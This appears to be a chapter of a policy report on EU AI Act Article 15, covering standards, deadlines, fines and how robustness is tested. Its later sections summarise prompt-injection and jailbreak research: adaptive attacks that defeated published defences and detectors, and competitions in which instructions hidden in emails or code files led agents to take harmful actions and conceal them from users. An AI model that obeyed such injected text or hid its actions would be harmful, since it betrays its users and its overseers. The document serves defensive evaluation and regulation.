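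Article 9 requires a risk management process that continues for as long as the system exists. The provider must first identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It then estimates how likely and how severe they are, including under foreseeable misuse, and later updates this assessment with what it learns from systems in use. Finally, it chooses measures to address the risks.

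The Act ranks these measures in order of preference. For the tumour-detection system, the provider should first reduce the risk through design as far as is technically feasible, perhaps by training on images from many scanners. It should then control the risks it can't remove, for instance by sending unfamiliar images straight to a radiologist. It must also inform the hospital about the remaining limits and, where appropriate, offer training. The risk left over from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be "acceptable".

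The provider may also balance one requirement against another. For example, if a stronger defence against altered images meant more missed tumours, and few people had reason to tamper with the images, the provider could justify a weaker defence but would need to record why.

Article 9 does not specify who decides what risk is acceptable. The provider normally decides first, because biometric systems are the only Annex III use that currently involves an independent assessment body. National authorities can disagree after the system is on the market.

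Open wording has advantages. The same article has to cover a lift controller and a program that marks exams, and no single accuracy figure would suit both. A fixed list of defences would also go out of date, because attackers adapt to published defences. A law that demanded complete resistance to attack would either ban these systems or go unenforced.

Critics are also right that Article 15 is vague. Two providers acting in good faith could build very different protections from it, and authorities in 27 countries could judge the same system differently. A small company may learn what "appropriate" means only when an authority tells it that it has fallen short. Schnitzer and colleagues think the Act deliberately gives little detail on accuracy and robustness, leaving the engineering to standards and later legal acts. That is sensible as long as someone does the engineering. The Act also requires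 the Commission to write guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, but the harmonised standards are late, which is one reason the EU postponed the rules.

### Two other ways to show cybersecurity compliance

Under Article 42(2), providers can use a certificate issued under the Cybersecurity Act as an alternative to harmonised standards. However, a certificate that covers only encryption and access control would not show that anyone had checked for poisoned training data.

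The other way is through the Cyber Resilience Act. Besides its reporting duties, that law requires manufacturers to design their products securely, sell them without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and fix new vulnerabilities during a support period. According to the summary of its Article 12 on EUR-Lex, the EU's online database of law, an AI system counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of the AI Act's Article 15 if the system and the manufacturer's processes both meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements. This applies only to the extent that the cybersecurity part is covered by the manufacturer's declaration of conformity, the formal document in which a manufacturer takes responsibility for compliance.

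General software security is therefore not sufficient. A manufacturer who wants to use this route for an AI system also has to deal with attacks such as adversarial examples, or the declaration will not cover them. The requirement for secure processes fills some of the gap that paragraph 5 leaves on organisational measures.

The 2026 amendments added a matching provision, Article 42(3), to the AI Act. The legislators added it to make the existing link easier to find and stated that it should not change how the two laws interact.

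Neither route covers accuracy or robustness, which the provider must demonstrate separately. The Cyber Resilience Act also excludes medical devices, which have their own product law, so the maker of the tumour-detection system can't use that route. Makers of other connected products could save considerably. Most of the Cyber Resilience Act applies from 11 December 2027, nine days after Article 15 starts to apply to Annex III systems, and many companies will be preparing for both at once.

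### The new dates

Under the original Act, the high-risk rules would have applied to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products from 2 August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. It left the wording of Article 15 unchanged.

Sources give different dates for the EU's adoption of the omnibus because they refer to different steps. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records Parliament's vote on 16 June. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, approved the text on 29 June. The presidents of both institutions signed it on 8 July, the date in its official title. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July,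 six days before the original high-risk rules would have started to apply.

The legislators said they delayed the requirements mainly because standards and other guidance were late, as were the national authorities that should supervise the rules. In their view, applying the requirements on time would have made compliance much more expensive.

A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, but the exemption has no end date for other systems.

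This exemption could discourage providers from fixing security weaknesses in old systems. Retraining a model to remove a weakness might change the design enough to bring the system under the full requirements, and the omnibus does not specify whether a security fix counts as a significant change. Guidance that let providers make such fixes without losing the exemption would solve this problem.

Critics object to the omnibus for opposite reasons. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are mostly cosmetic, so they only give the EU more time. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, a joint analysis by several European organisations, objects that the EU reopened the law before some of its most important safeguards applied. It argues that the Commission should have supported the existing rules with guidance,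 resources, enforcement and timely standards.

Raposo is right about the text of Article 15, which has not changed since 2025, so providers who found it too demanding or too vague then still face the same problem. But "cosmetic" understates the changes in scope, which removed machinery from the article's direct application. AlgorithmWatch has the better argument about the cause of the delay. The requirements were not ready to apply because the supporting work was late, and a new date helps only if that work is finished by then.

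### Fines

Under Article 99 of the Act, a provider whose high-risk system breaches Article 15 will face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. Giving authorities incorrect or misleading information carries a separate maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. The omnibus extended this rule to "small mid-caps", companies that have recently outgrown the definition of a medium-sized business. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million now risks a fine of at most €3 million for breaching Article 15, down from €15 million.

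National authorities will impose most of these fines. The omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for certain systems, mainly those where the same company, or group of companies, developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. Regulated products and several sensitive public uses stay with national authorities. The AI Office can impose fines up to the same limits, and if a company ignores an order to correct a breach, it can add a daily penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. Regulators cannot punish a breach of Article 15 until the article applies, which will first happen in December 2027, for Annex III systems.

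## How do standards turn these duties into controls?

Article 15 of the AI Act leaves providers to work out what an "appropriate" level of robustness and cybersecurity is. Technical standards should translate that requirement into steps that an engineer can take and an auditor can check. The EU has regulated products this way since 1985, with short requirements in the law and the technical detail in standards. By October 2026, the Commission had cited only one standard under the Act, on quality management, while those on cybersecurity and robustness were still in development.

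### From a legal goal to a presumption of compliance

The Commission first sends a request to one or more of the three recognised European standards bodies: CEN, CENELEC (which handles electrical engineering) and ETSI (which grew out of telecommunications). Their committees write the standard. The Commission then reviews it and, as the European Ombudsman explains, cites it in the Official Journal only if the assessment is positive. The citation creates the presumption of compliance, which lawyers call a presumption of conformity.

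The presumption mainly shifts the burden of proof. Without a cited standard, the maker of a tumour-detection system must persuade an authority that it chose the right tests and pass marks. If the maker can instead show that it followed each clause of a cited standard, an authority that still objects has to show what is wrong with the system. Providers of biometric systems can also assess their own systems, instead of paying an independent body to do it, if they apply harmonised standards that cover the requirements.

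A provider that follows a standard is presumed to comply only with the requirements the standard covers. Following a standard on quality management, for example, creates no presumption that the provider's system can resist data poisoning. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* includes this limit, which comes from Article 40 of the Act.

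Companies that offer general-purpose models can't yet get a presumption of conformity. The Commission has not requested any standards for these models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026. The Commission points companies to the Code of Practice instead, but signing the Code does not create a presumption.

### Missed deadlines

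In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that date, and the Commission updated its request in June 2025. The European Parliament's briefing gives the new deadline as August 2025, but a Council of the EU timeline gives it as August 2026. By August 2026, only the standard on quality management was ready.

CEN and CENELEC adopted that standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert records that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for organisations in any sector that provide AI systems. A quality management system is the set of procedures, responsibilities and checks a company uses to make sure its products meet the rules. It can ensure that somebody tests a model and records the result, but the required result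 has to be set separately.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the remaining work by letting AI standards skip the formal vote, the last stage of approval, if the public consultation before it had a positive outcome. Under this arrangement, described in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), comments from the consultation are left for the next version. The two bodies call the measure exceptional and temporary. It saves time, but a flaw that a reviewer finds during the consultation could remain in the published standard. If the Commission then cited the standard, providers could rely on the flawed clause until a new version replaced it.

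The robustness standard is further behind than the cybersecurity standard. Accuracy and robustness used to share one draft. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), a record from the Serbian standards institute (ISS), shows that draft moving through the early stages until May 2026. On 4 August 2026, the European committee started again with a separate project for each property. The German standards body (DIN) has a page for the robustness project, also titled *AI trustworthiness framework*, which lists a planned number, EN 18229-5, but no draft. DIN has a similar page for accuracy.

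The high-risk rules start to apply on 2 December 2027, just under 16 months after the restart. EN 18286 took about a year from the start of its public consultation to its citation. At that pace, a robustness draft would have to go out for consultation by about December 2026 to be finished when the rules start to apply. Providers need the finished standard much earlier than that, because they have to design and test their systems against it.

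CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that the Commission is drafting interim guidelines in case the standards are late again and miss the 2027 deadline. The guidelines would help providers understand how the Commission interprets the law, but following them would not create a presumption of conformity.

Outsiders also have trouble following the work. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, the European Ombudsman calls on the Commission to make the standards bodies more open. The request is reasonable because these committees' texts can largely determine whether a company has obeyed the law. Even reading a draft can be expensive, as the German edition of the cybersecurity draft starts at €149.80 in DIN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

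### What the cybersecurity draft would require

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is the closest thing so far to a list of controls for Article 15's paragraph on cybersecurity. CEN sent it to its members for comment in May 2026, and the German consultation ended on 15 July, but the text can still change.

Under the draft, a provider first records what the system is for, how and where it operates, and which of its parts an attacker might target. The provider then identifies AI-specific vulnerabilities and threats and decides which risks matter. The results feed into the risk management process that Article 9 already requires, so the provider doesn't need to run a second one.

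Next, the provider selects its measures. The draft pairs each of the five items on Article 15's list, from data poisoning to model flaws, with each of the article's five verbs, from "prevent" to "control", which gives 25 headings. For data poisoning, "detect" covers finding an attack or an attempt, for instance by analysing the training data. "Control" covers limiting the consequences so that the system can keep running at an acceptable level of risk. Finally, the provider tests the measures against acceptance criteria and documents the whole process.

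The draft also takes a position on some questions that Article 15 leaves open. It counts both indirect prompt injection and "direct prompt injection", in which the attacker types the instructions into the system, as attacks. This supports treating at least some jailbreaks of high-risk systems as a cybersecurity matter. The draft covers organisational as well as technical solutions, whereas the article's paragraph on cybersecurity covers only technical ones. But the organisational controls it recommends are in an informative annex, so a provider could ignore them and still conform.

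The draft only partly covers theft of model weights. Its definition of a confidentiality attack includes extracting a model's parameters, but according to a note, such attacks exploit the system's outputs, responses or interfaces. This describes extraction through queries. If someone logs in with a stolen password and downloads the weights, that is a conventional cybersecurity problem, which the draft leaves to other standards, so a provider could follow every clause and still have a badly protected server.

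It is unclear how firmly the finished standard will bind the providers who use it. The draft promises "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure is adequate. It also lets providers substitute another measure for a technique that is not reasonably attainable, if they justify the substitution in their technical documentation. Some exception is necessary because defences against attacks on AI are immature and don't suit every system, but providers may use it whenever a measure is expensive. Even so, the standard would give authorities a fixed set of questions to ask, which Article 15 alone does not.

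### ETSI's baseline for any AI system

ETSI has already finished a broader security standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025). It covers AI systems, including generative AI, whether or not they are high-risk, but excludes systems that academics build only for research and will never deploy. ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

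ETSI's standard for AI security began as British policy. In November 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and agencies from other countries published guidelines for secure AI system development. The UK government built on them in its voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025. ETSI turned the British code into a technical specification in April 2025 and into a European Standard that December. Seven of the standard's 13 principles refer to the 2023 guidelines, and its definition of end-users still mentions "the voluntary Code".

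The 2023 guidelines cover design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. The ETSI standard has a fifth phase for the end of a system's life, which requires secure deletion of the data and the model.

| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security as well as performance; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility |
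| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate |
| Secure deployment | 10. Inform and support end-users and others affected |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Maintain updates and patches; 12. Monitor the system's behaviour |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly |

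Each principle contains numbered provisions, most of which assign a task to a particular role, such as the developer or the organisation that runs the system. Provisions that use "shall" are requirements, which an organisation has to meet before it can claim to conform, while those that use "should" are recommendations, which it can decline. Because the standard is voluntary, even the requirements bind only organisations that choose to follow it or promise to in a contract.

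Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain a requirement ("shall") and 23 contain only a recommendation ("should"). The balance varies a lot between principles. All six provisions on the supply chain are requirements, but only three of the ten on testing and monitoring are. Developers must test a system for security before releasing it, but are only advised to use independent testers. The organisation that runs the system must keep logs, but is only advised to analyse them. A company could therefore conform without using independent testers or analysing its logs.

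Principle 8, on documentation, turns a general aim into specific controls. Public training data may be poisoned, and developers will probably discover this only after training, if at all. The standard therefore requires them to document where public data came from, how they obtained it and how the model uses it. They should also record at least the source, such as the address of each web page they copied, and the date and time.

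Suppose an attacker buys an expired web domain in March and fills it with poisoned text, and researchers expose the attack in September. A developer with full records can look up the domain and see whether it copied its pages before or after March. If it copied them before, it has nothing to repair. If it copied them afterwards, it knows which training runs to examine and which saved versions of the model are clean. A developer that recorded only "public web pages, collected by our crawler" can't do any of this. Yet recording the address and time is only recommended, so a developer might conform with the less useful record.

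The same principle requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes for the model components they share. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing the file changes the string. A hospital that downloads a model can compute the hash itself and compare it with the published one. If the two differ, the file has changed since the developer published the hash. The comparison can't detect a backdoor that was already in the model by then. Principle 7 partly covers that case by requiring developers and operators to evaluate released models again before using them.

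The ETSI standard gives robustness much less attention. One provision requires developers and operators to ensure systems can withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and failures. This is about as general as Article 15, and the standard gives no measure of success. ETSI publishes separate guides with implementation examples and on assessing conformity, so auditors don't have to rely on the standard alone.

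The "EN" in ETSI's EN 304 223 stands for European Standard and doesn't make the document a harmonised standard under the AI Act. The European Commission addressed its request for AI Act standards to CEN and CENELEC, not to ETSI, and has not cited EN 304 223 in the Official Journal for the Act. Unlike prEN 18282, the ETSI standard has no annex matching its clauses to the Act's requirements. A provider can still offer compliance with it as evidence of good practice, but has to make its own legal argument that this meets the Act's requirements. The provider may want to use both documents, because the ETSI standard covers staff training, access control and vulnerability reporting, while prEN 18282 leaves conventional security to other standards.

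### Adding AI to an existing security programme

Many companies and public bodies already run a security programme with its own controls, audits and budget. Several control catalogues extend these programmes to AI, so organisations don't need to build separate ones.

NIST's control overlays are the most specific. NIST's SP 800-53 is a large general catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies use. An overlay selects the controls that matter for one kind of system and adapts them. In an August 2025 concept paper, NIST proposed overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. For example, one SP 800-53 control calls for an inventory of system components. An overlay could specify that the inventory must include models, training datasets and system prompts (the standing instructions that shape a model's behaviour). A security team would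 know how to implement and audit that requirement.

NIST's Cyber AI Profile is less detailed and more useful to managers. Its preliminary draft of December 2025 builds on the Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's widely used list of security outcomes, and suggests which outcomes to prioritise where AI is involved. It covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Much of it therefore applies to any organisation that criminals might attack with AI, including those with no AI of their own.

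The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for managing AI across an organisation, and independent auditors can certify compliance. Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch* discusses its new German edition alongside EN 18286. The two standards are easy to confuse because both concern management systems, but only EN 18286 creates a presumption of conformity under the AI Act. A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 has probably done some of the work EN 18286 requires, but it still has to show how that work meets Article 17.

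ISO/IEC 27090 covers threats to AI systems and possible responses. It was still a draft in May 2026, when prEN 18282 used its definition of data poisoning. Because it contains guidance, not requirements, a company will be able to use it to choose controls but not to prove that those controls are sufficient.

This approach is quick and cheap, and it puts AI under the control of people who already deal with attackers. Annex B of prEN 18282 similarly recommends adopting an AI management system and including AI in the organisation's existing security management. The drawback is that security programmes are mainly designed to detect intruders. If a hospital's new scanner makes a tumour-detection system less accurate, no alarm will sound, because there was no attack. These catalogues can improve cybersecurity considerably, but they leave accidental failures to a robustness standard that does not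 yet exist.

### Can one standard set robustness levels for every use?

The planned European standards are mostly horizontal, meaning they apply to all sectors. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, argue that this can't work for robustness, because a system is only robust in some respect and against some kind of change. A standard therefore has to address which aspect of performance must stay stable and which disturbances the system must withstand.

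The answers depend on the use. A filter that selects safe videos for children should almost never let a harmful one through, even if it blocks many harmless ones. A shop may accept false alarms from an AI system that catches most thieves. A single limit on lost accuracy would suit neither, because it treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. The answers also depend on the data and the type of model. Engineers can test an image classifier with blur or simulated bad weather, but they need to test a text classifier with typing errors and changed words.

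Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. One team tested a kidney cancer classifier with six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths. The other trained a tuberculosis classifier on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both measured how well the model separated positive from negative cases before and after the disturbance, but their tests otherwise had almost nothing in common.

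The comparison shows that researchers test robustness in very different ways, but it is weaker evidence that the two systems need different rules. A kidney cancer classifier will also receive images from unfamiliar hospitals, and somebody could tamper with a chest X-ray. A horizontal standard that required every provider to consider both deliberate attacks and changed conditions would have exposed a gap in each study.

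Tamponi and colleagues want to keep horizontal standards, which would set shared principles and terms, but add layers beneath them. Standards for each domain, such as healthcare, would list the disturbances that matter there, with their causes and possible remedies. Below these, the European standards bodies would maintain a repository of recommended tests, metrics and benchmarks, and providers could propose new methods and share what they learn. The repository could change faster than a standard. It would also point providers to suitable regulatory sandboxes, where they can test systems under an authority's supervision.

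According to Tamponi and colleagues, the Commission's Joint Research Centre has argued for the opposite emphasis, with a small number of horizontal standards for the Act that are "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" and sector-specific provisions only where strictly necessary. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that one document can be both general and precise, and they point out that the Commission's original request allows and, where relevant, encourages standards for particular domains. Under that request, a standard that can't cover every purpose should at least offer a range of technical options, with guidance on choosing between them.

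Starting with horizontal rules has good practical advantages. Annex III alone covers eight areas, and the committee has not yet published a draft of even one robustness standard. Writing eight would take far longer. With separate standards, a company that sells similar software to banks and employers would also have to follow two sets of rules, and authorities would have to decide which set applied to products that fit neither. One weakness of the repository is that a provider could propose a test that its own product happens to pass, so the standards bodies would need independent experts to check each proposal.

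But Tamponi and colleagues are right that a vague standard could be worse than a late one. If it only required providers to choose suitable tests and thresholds, it would repeat Article 15 and add a presumption of conformity, making a provider with weak tests harder to challenge than under the law alone. A horizontal standard can avoid this without setting a threshold for every use. It could require each provider to list the disturbances it expects, justify any it leaves out, set a minimum level of performance before testing, and report results under both normal and disturbed conditions. The abandoned joint draft on accuracy and robustness was to include a method for adapting general requirements to particular domains, so the committee has at least considered the problem. Standards for individual domains could follow, starting where a wrong output can injure someone and engineers already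 agree on the tests.

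## How is resistance to faults and attacks tested?

Until Europe has a robustness standard, providers choose their own tests and pass marks under Article 15 of the AI Act. Two honest testers can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same system by using different measures or attackers.

### The basic measures

Most tests start from accuracy. The accuracy drop compares ordinary ("clean") data with disturbed data, such as blurred images:

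accuracy drop = accuracy on clean data − accuracy on disturbed data

Accuracy under attack is the share of cases that a system still gets right after an attacker has tried to alter each one:

accuracy under attack = cases that stay correct against every attempt within the budget ÷ all cases

The attack budget limits how far the attacker may change an input and how many attempts they get. A robustness figure means little without a stated budget, because every image classifier fails if the attacker may replace the whole image.

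To measure consistency, a tester records accuracy at several points in time, A₁ to A_T, and calculates how far the results spread around their mean, Ā:

variance = [(A₁ − Ā)² + … + (A_T − Ā)²] ÷ T

Variance does not depend on the order of the results. Monthly accuracies of 95%, 93%, 91% and 89% have a variance of 5 in any order, though only this order shows a steady decline. A tester should therefore also report the trend and the worst month.

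For language models, testers usually report the attack success rate, which is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A classifier checks 1,000 X-ray images, 100 of which contain a tumour. The hospital requires at least 85% accuracy.

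| Condition | Correct cases | Accuracy | Accuracy drop | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 950 | 95% | – | Pass |
| Images with noise | 870 | 87% | 8 points | Pass |
| Images under attack | 610 | 61% | 34 points | Fail |

The result of a noise test can depend on the metric. Suppose that on clean images the classifier finds 90 of the 100 tumours and correctly clears 860 of the 900 healthy patients. With noise, it finds only 50 tumours and clears 820 patients. Accuracy is still 87%, but the share of tumours found, which engineers call recall, has fallen from 90% to 50%, which no hospital should accept.

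The result of an attack test depends on how much the attacker is allowed to change the input. Suppose the attacker in the table could change the brightness of each pixel by up to 2%. The classifier might get 880 cases right and pass if the limit were 0.5%, but get only 150 right if it were 4%. A provider that published only the result for 0.5% could make its classifier seem robust while reporting accurate numbers.

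### How small failure rates add up

If an attack succeeds in 1% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 10% over 10 attempts and about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) over 100. The rate per attempt can therefore understate the risk, since one success may be all an attacker needs and software can easily make 100 attempts.

Repeated attacks are rarely independent in practice. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for a model from the AI company Anthropic on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. A single strong prompt injection succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time, and 100 attempts 63%. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100.

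One likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If attacks succeed 2% of the time in half the scenarios and never in the rest, the average success rate for one attempt is 1%. After 100 attempts, the attacker has succeeded in only about 43% of scenarios, not the 63% given by the formula. The formula can also underestimate the danger, because an attacker may learn from every refusal. Testers should therefore measure the success rate over repeated attempts directly instead of calculating it from the rate for one attempt.

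### Defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defences had let almost no attacks through in their designers' reported tests. Such tests usually use a fixed list of old attacks, or a general-purpose attack program with little computing time. Nasr and colleagues instead chose an attack to suit each defence and gave it plenty of computing power.

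In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes an attack, tries it on the defended model, scores the result and uses the score to propose a better one. In one version, a language model rewrites the most promising attempts. In another, the attacking model is trained on the scores. The researchers also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

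Adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences tested. Two of the defences try to keep the model focused on its user's request, one by marking which text to trust and the other by repeating the request. Fixed attacks from a benchmark succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the success rate was 2% for fixed attacks and 96% for adaptive ones.

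Detectors that screen text separately from the main model did little better. Adaptive attacks evaded three of the four detectors more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Another defence relied on a check that attackers were not supposed to know about. Attacks got past it 76% of the time when attackers did not know about the check and 95% when they did.

These results show that attackers can break the defences, and that the near-zero figures originally reported were very weak evidence of the defences' strength. They do not show how often criminals would break them. Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not study how much effort an attack takes, and some of their attacks used feedback, such as a detector's confidence score, that a real attacker might not have. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

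### Public competitions

Public competitions test commercial models against attacks from large numbers of people. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. Instructions hidden in outside material worked much better than instructions typed in directly. For breaches of confidentiality, hidden instructions succeeded 29.8% of the time, compared with 7.8% for direct ones. When the organisers reran a selection of the attacks, a single query got models to break the rules in 20% to 60% of the test behaviours, depending on the model. With ten queries, the figure was close to 100% for most models.

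In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a competition in which participants hid instructions in something an AI agent would read, such as an email or a code file. An attack usually counted only if the agent took the harmful action and then gave its user an answer that did not reveal it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still found at least one successful attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted.

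The overall attack success rate depends heavily on whether it is calculated from all attempts or only from those submitted for judging. Participants could see the agent's answer to an attack before deciding whether to submit it. They submitted about 68,000 attacks, of which 8,648 succeeded, which is 12.8% of submissions and 3.2% of all attempts. The lower figure may miss some successes because nobody judged the unsubmitted attempts.

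Participants had an advantage over most real attackers because they could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn. That claim seems too strong, since a more skilled attacker could do better. OpenAI later ran its automated attacker, GPT-Red, on a replica of the competition, with its own model GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human attackers.

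The GPT-Red result also reverses an earlier finding. On a selection of Nasr and colleagues' scenarios, people collectively succeeded every time, while automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The two studies used different targets and scenarios, and OpenAI was testing its own tool, so it is too early to drop human testers. But developers can no longer assume that a human competition will find most of what an attacker could.

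### Results on models from 2026

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li varied only the number of rounds an attacker got, keeping the 21 scenarios, the attackers, the models and the scoring the same. Automated attackers succeeded at most 1% of the time with one round. With 15 rounds and the chance to read earlier answers, they succeeded between 8.3% and 19.0% of the time, depending on the model. Using three different attacking models instead of the best single one uncovered up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks.

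Overall, attacks succeeded about equally often against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (11.1%). In one scenario, though, they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and only 7% of the time against GPT-5.4. The samples for single scenarios were small, so the true rate for Opus could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 80%. Even 36% is far above its overall rate, so buyers need results for tasks like their own.

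Whether an attack succeeds can depend more on the setting than on the model. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts to attack Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the latter rate to 57.1%. VentureBeat reports that single attempts against the later Opus 4.8 in a coding environment succeeded 7.03% of the time, or 2.09% with safeguards. The attacks and environments may have changed between the two tests, so the higher rate in coding does not necessarily mean that the newer model is weaker.

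OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra resists prompt injection much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own test, the share of queries in which the model resisted an indirect injection rose from 96.23% for Sol to 99.79% for Astra, so failures fell about 18-fold. In Gray Swan's test, which used 1,810 attacks from its 2026 competitions, the estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts fell only about threefold, from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra.

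The gap exists partly because the two tests use different measures, and probably also because OpenAI tested Astra with GPT-Red after training it against that kind of attacker. Gray Swan's 8.5% is better evidence of how Astra handles unfamiliar attacks. But people wrote those attacks before Astra's release, so the test does not measure how Astra handles attackers who study it and adapt.

OpenAI tests resistance to jailbreaks with a fixed set of prompts and with attackers that change their approach over several turns. The adaptive test allows the attacker n attempts, and the model passes only if it withstands all of them. Repeated attempts are closer to what a determined user would do. OpenAI reports that in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%.

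### Why passing a fixed test shows little

A fixed test gives every model the same inputs. This works well for faults, because noise in an X-ray image does not change in response to the classifier. A hospital can test a new version of the classifier on the same noisy images to learn whether it is better or worse than the old one.

Attackers respond to defenses, so they have no reason to keep using the attacks in a fixed set once a developer has blocked them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that a technique imitating a model's own reasoning succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against Sol. This was progress against a known technique, but Gray Swan's set of other attacks still had a 27.0% chance of succeeding against Sol within 15 attempts.

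A model's score also depends on which models the attacks were developed against. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on other models, the 44 that beat Opus 4.5 worked on each of the others between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A test set collected only from weak models could therefore make a strong one look perfect. Comparisons between model generations have a similar bias. OpenAI notes that its fixed jailbreak prompts were designed to beat its earlier models, so those models were bound to score worse than Astra.

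Repeating the same kind of attack adds only a little evidence that a system is secure. After about 6,000 attempted prompt injections had failed against one system, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, still advised against using a system where an injection could cause irreversible damage. If those attempts were independent, they would rule out a success rate above about 0.05% with 95% confidence, but only for similar attempts. A better attacker could succeed much more often. PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, claims that its *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark whose attacks succeed against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If that is true, the model had passed every earlier test of this kind and still had weaknesses.

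Nasr and colleagues conclude that no experiment can prove a defence robust. At best, a tester can report that a serious attempt to break the defence failed. Fixed tests are still useful for checking that an update has not brought back old weaknesses, and OpenAI uses them this way. If a system fails a fixed test, that also proves the weakness exists.

### What a mathematical guarantee covers

A formal guarantee replaces the search for a successful attack with a proof that none exists within certain limits. For an image x, it typically has this form:

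the classifier gives the same answer for every x′ whose distance from x is at most ε

The engineer chooses how to measure distance and how large ε is. Unlike any attack test, the proof then covers every change within ε, including those nobody has thought of.

Testers can combine proofs and attacks to narrow down a system's true worst-case accuracy. In the invented example, suppose an engineer can prove that 480 of the 1,000 images will keep their correct answers under any change within the 2% limit. The attack left 610 correct, so the true worst-case accuracy at that limit must lie between 48% and 61%. A stronger attack could lower the upper figure, and a better proof method could raise the lower one.

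The guarantee covers only disturbances within the chosen limit. A proof about small changes in brightness does not cover a sticker, a rotated image or a new scanner that changes the whole picture. The proof also shows only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. A classifier that never reports a tumour would pass because it gives the same answer under every disturbance, so the engineer in the example should count only images the classifier labels correctly. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, add that some verification is statistical and shows only that a condition holds with a stated probability.

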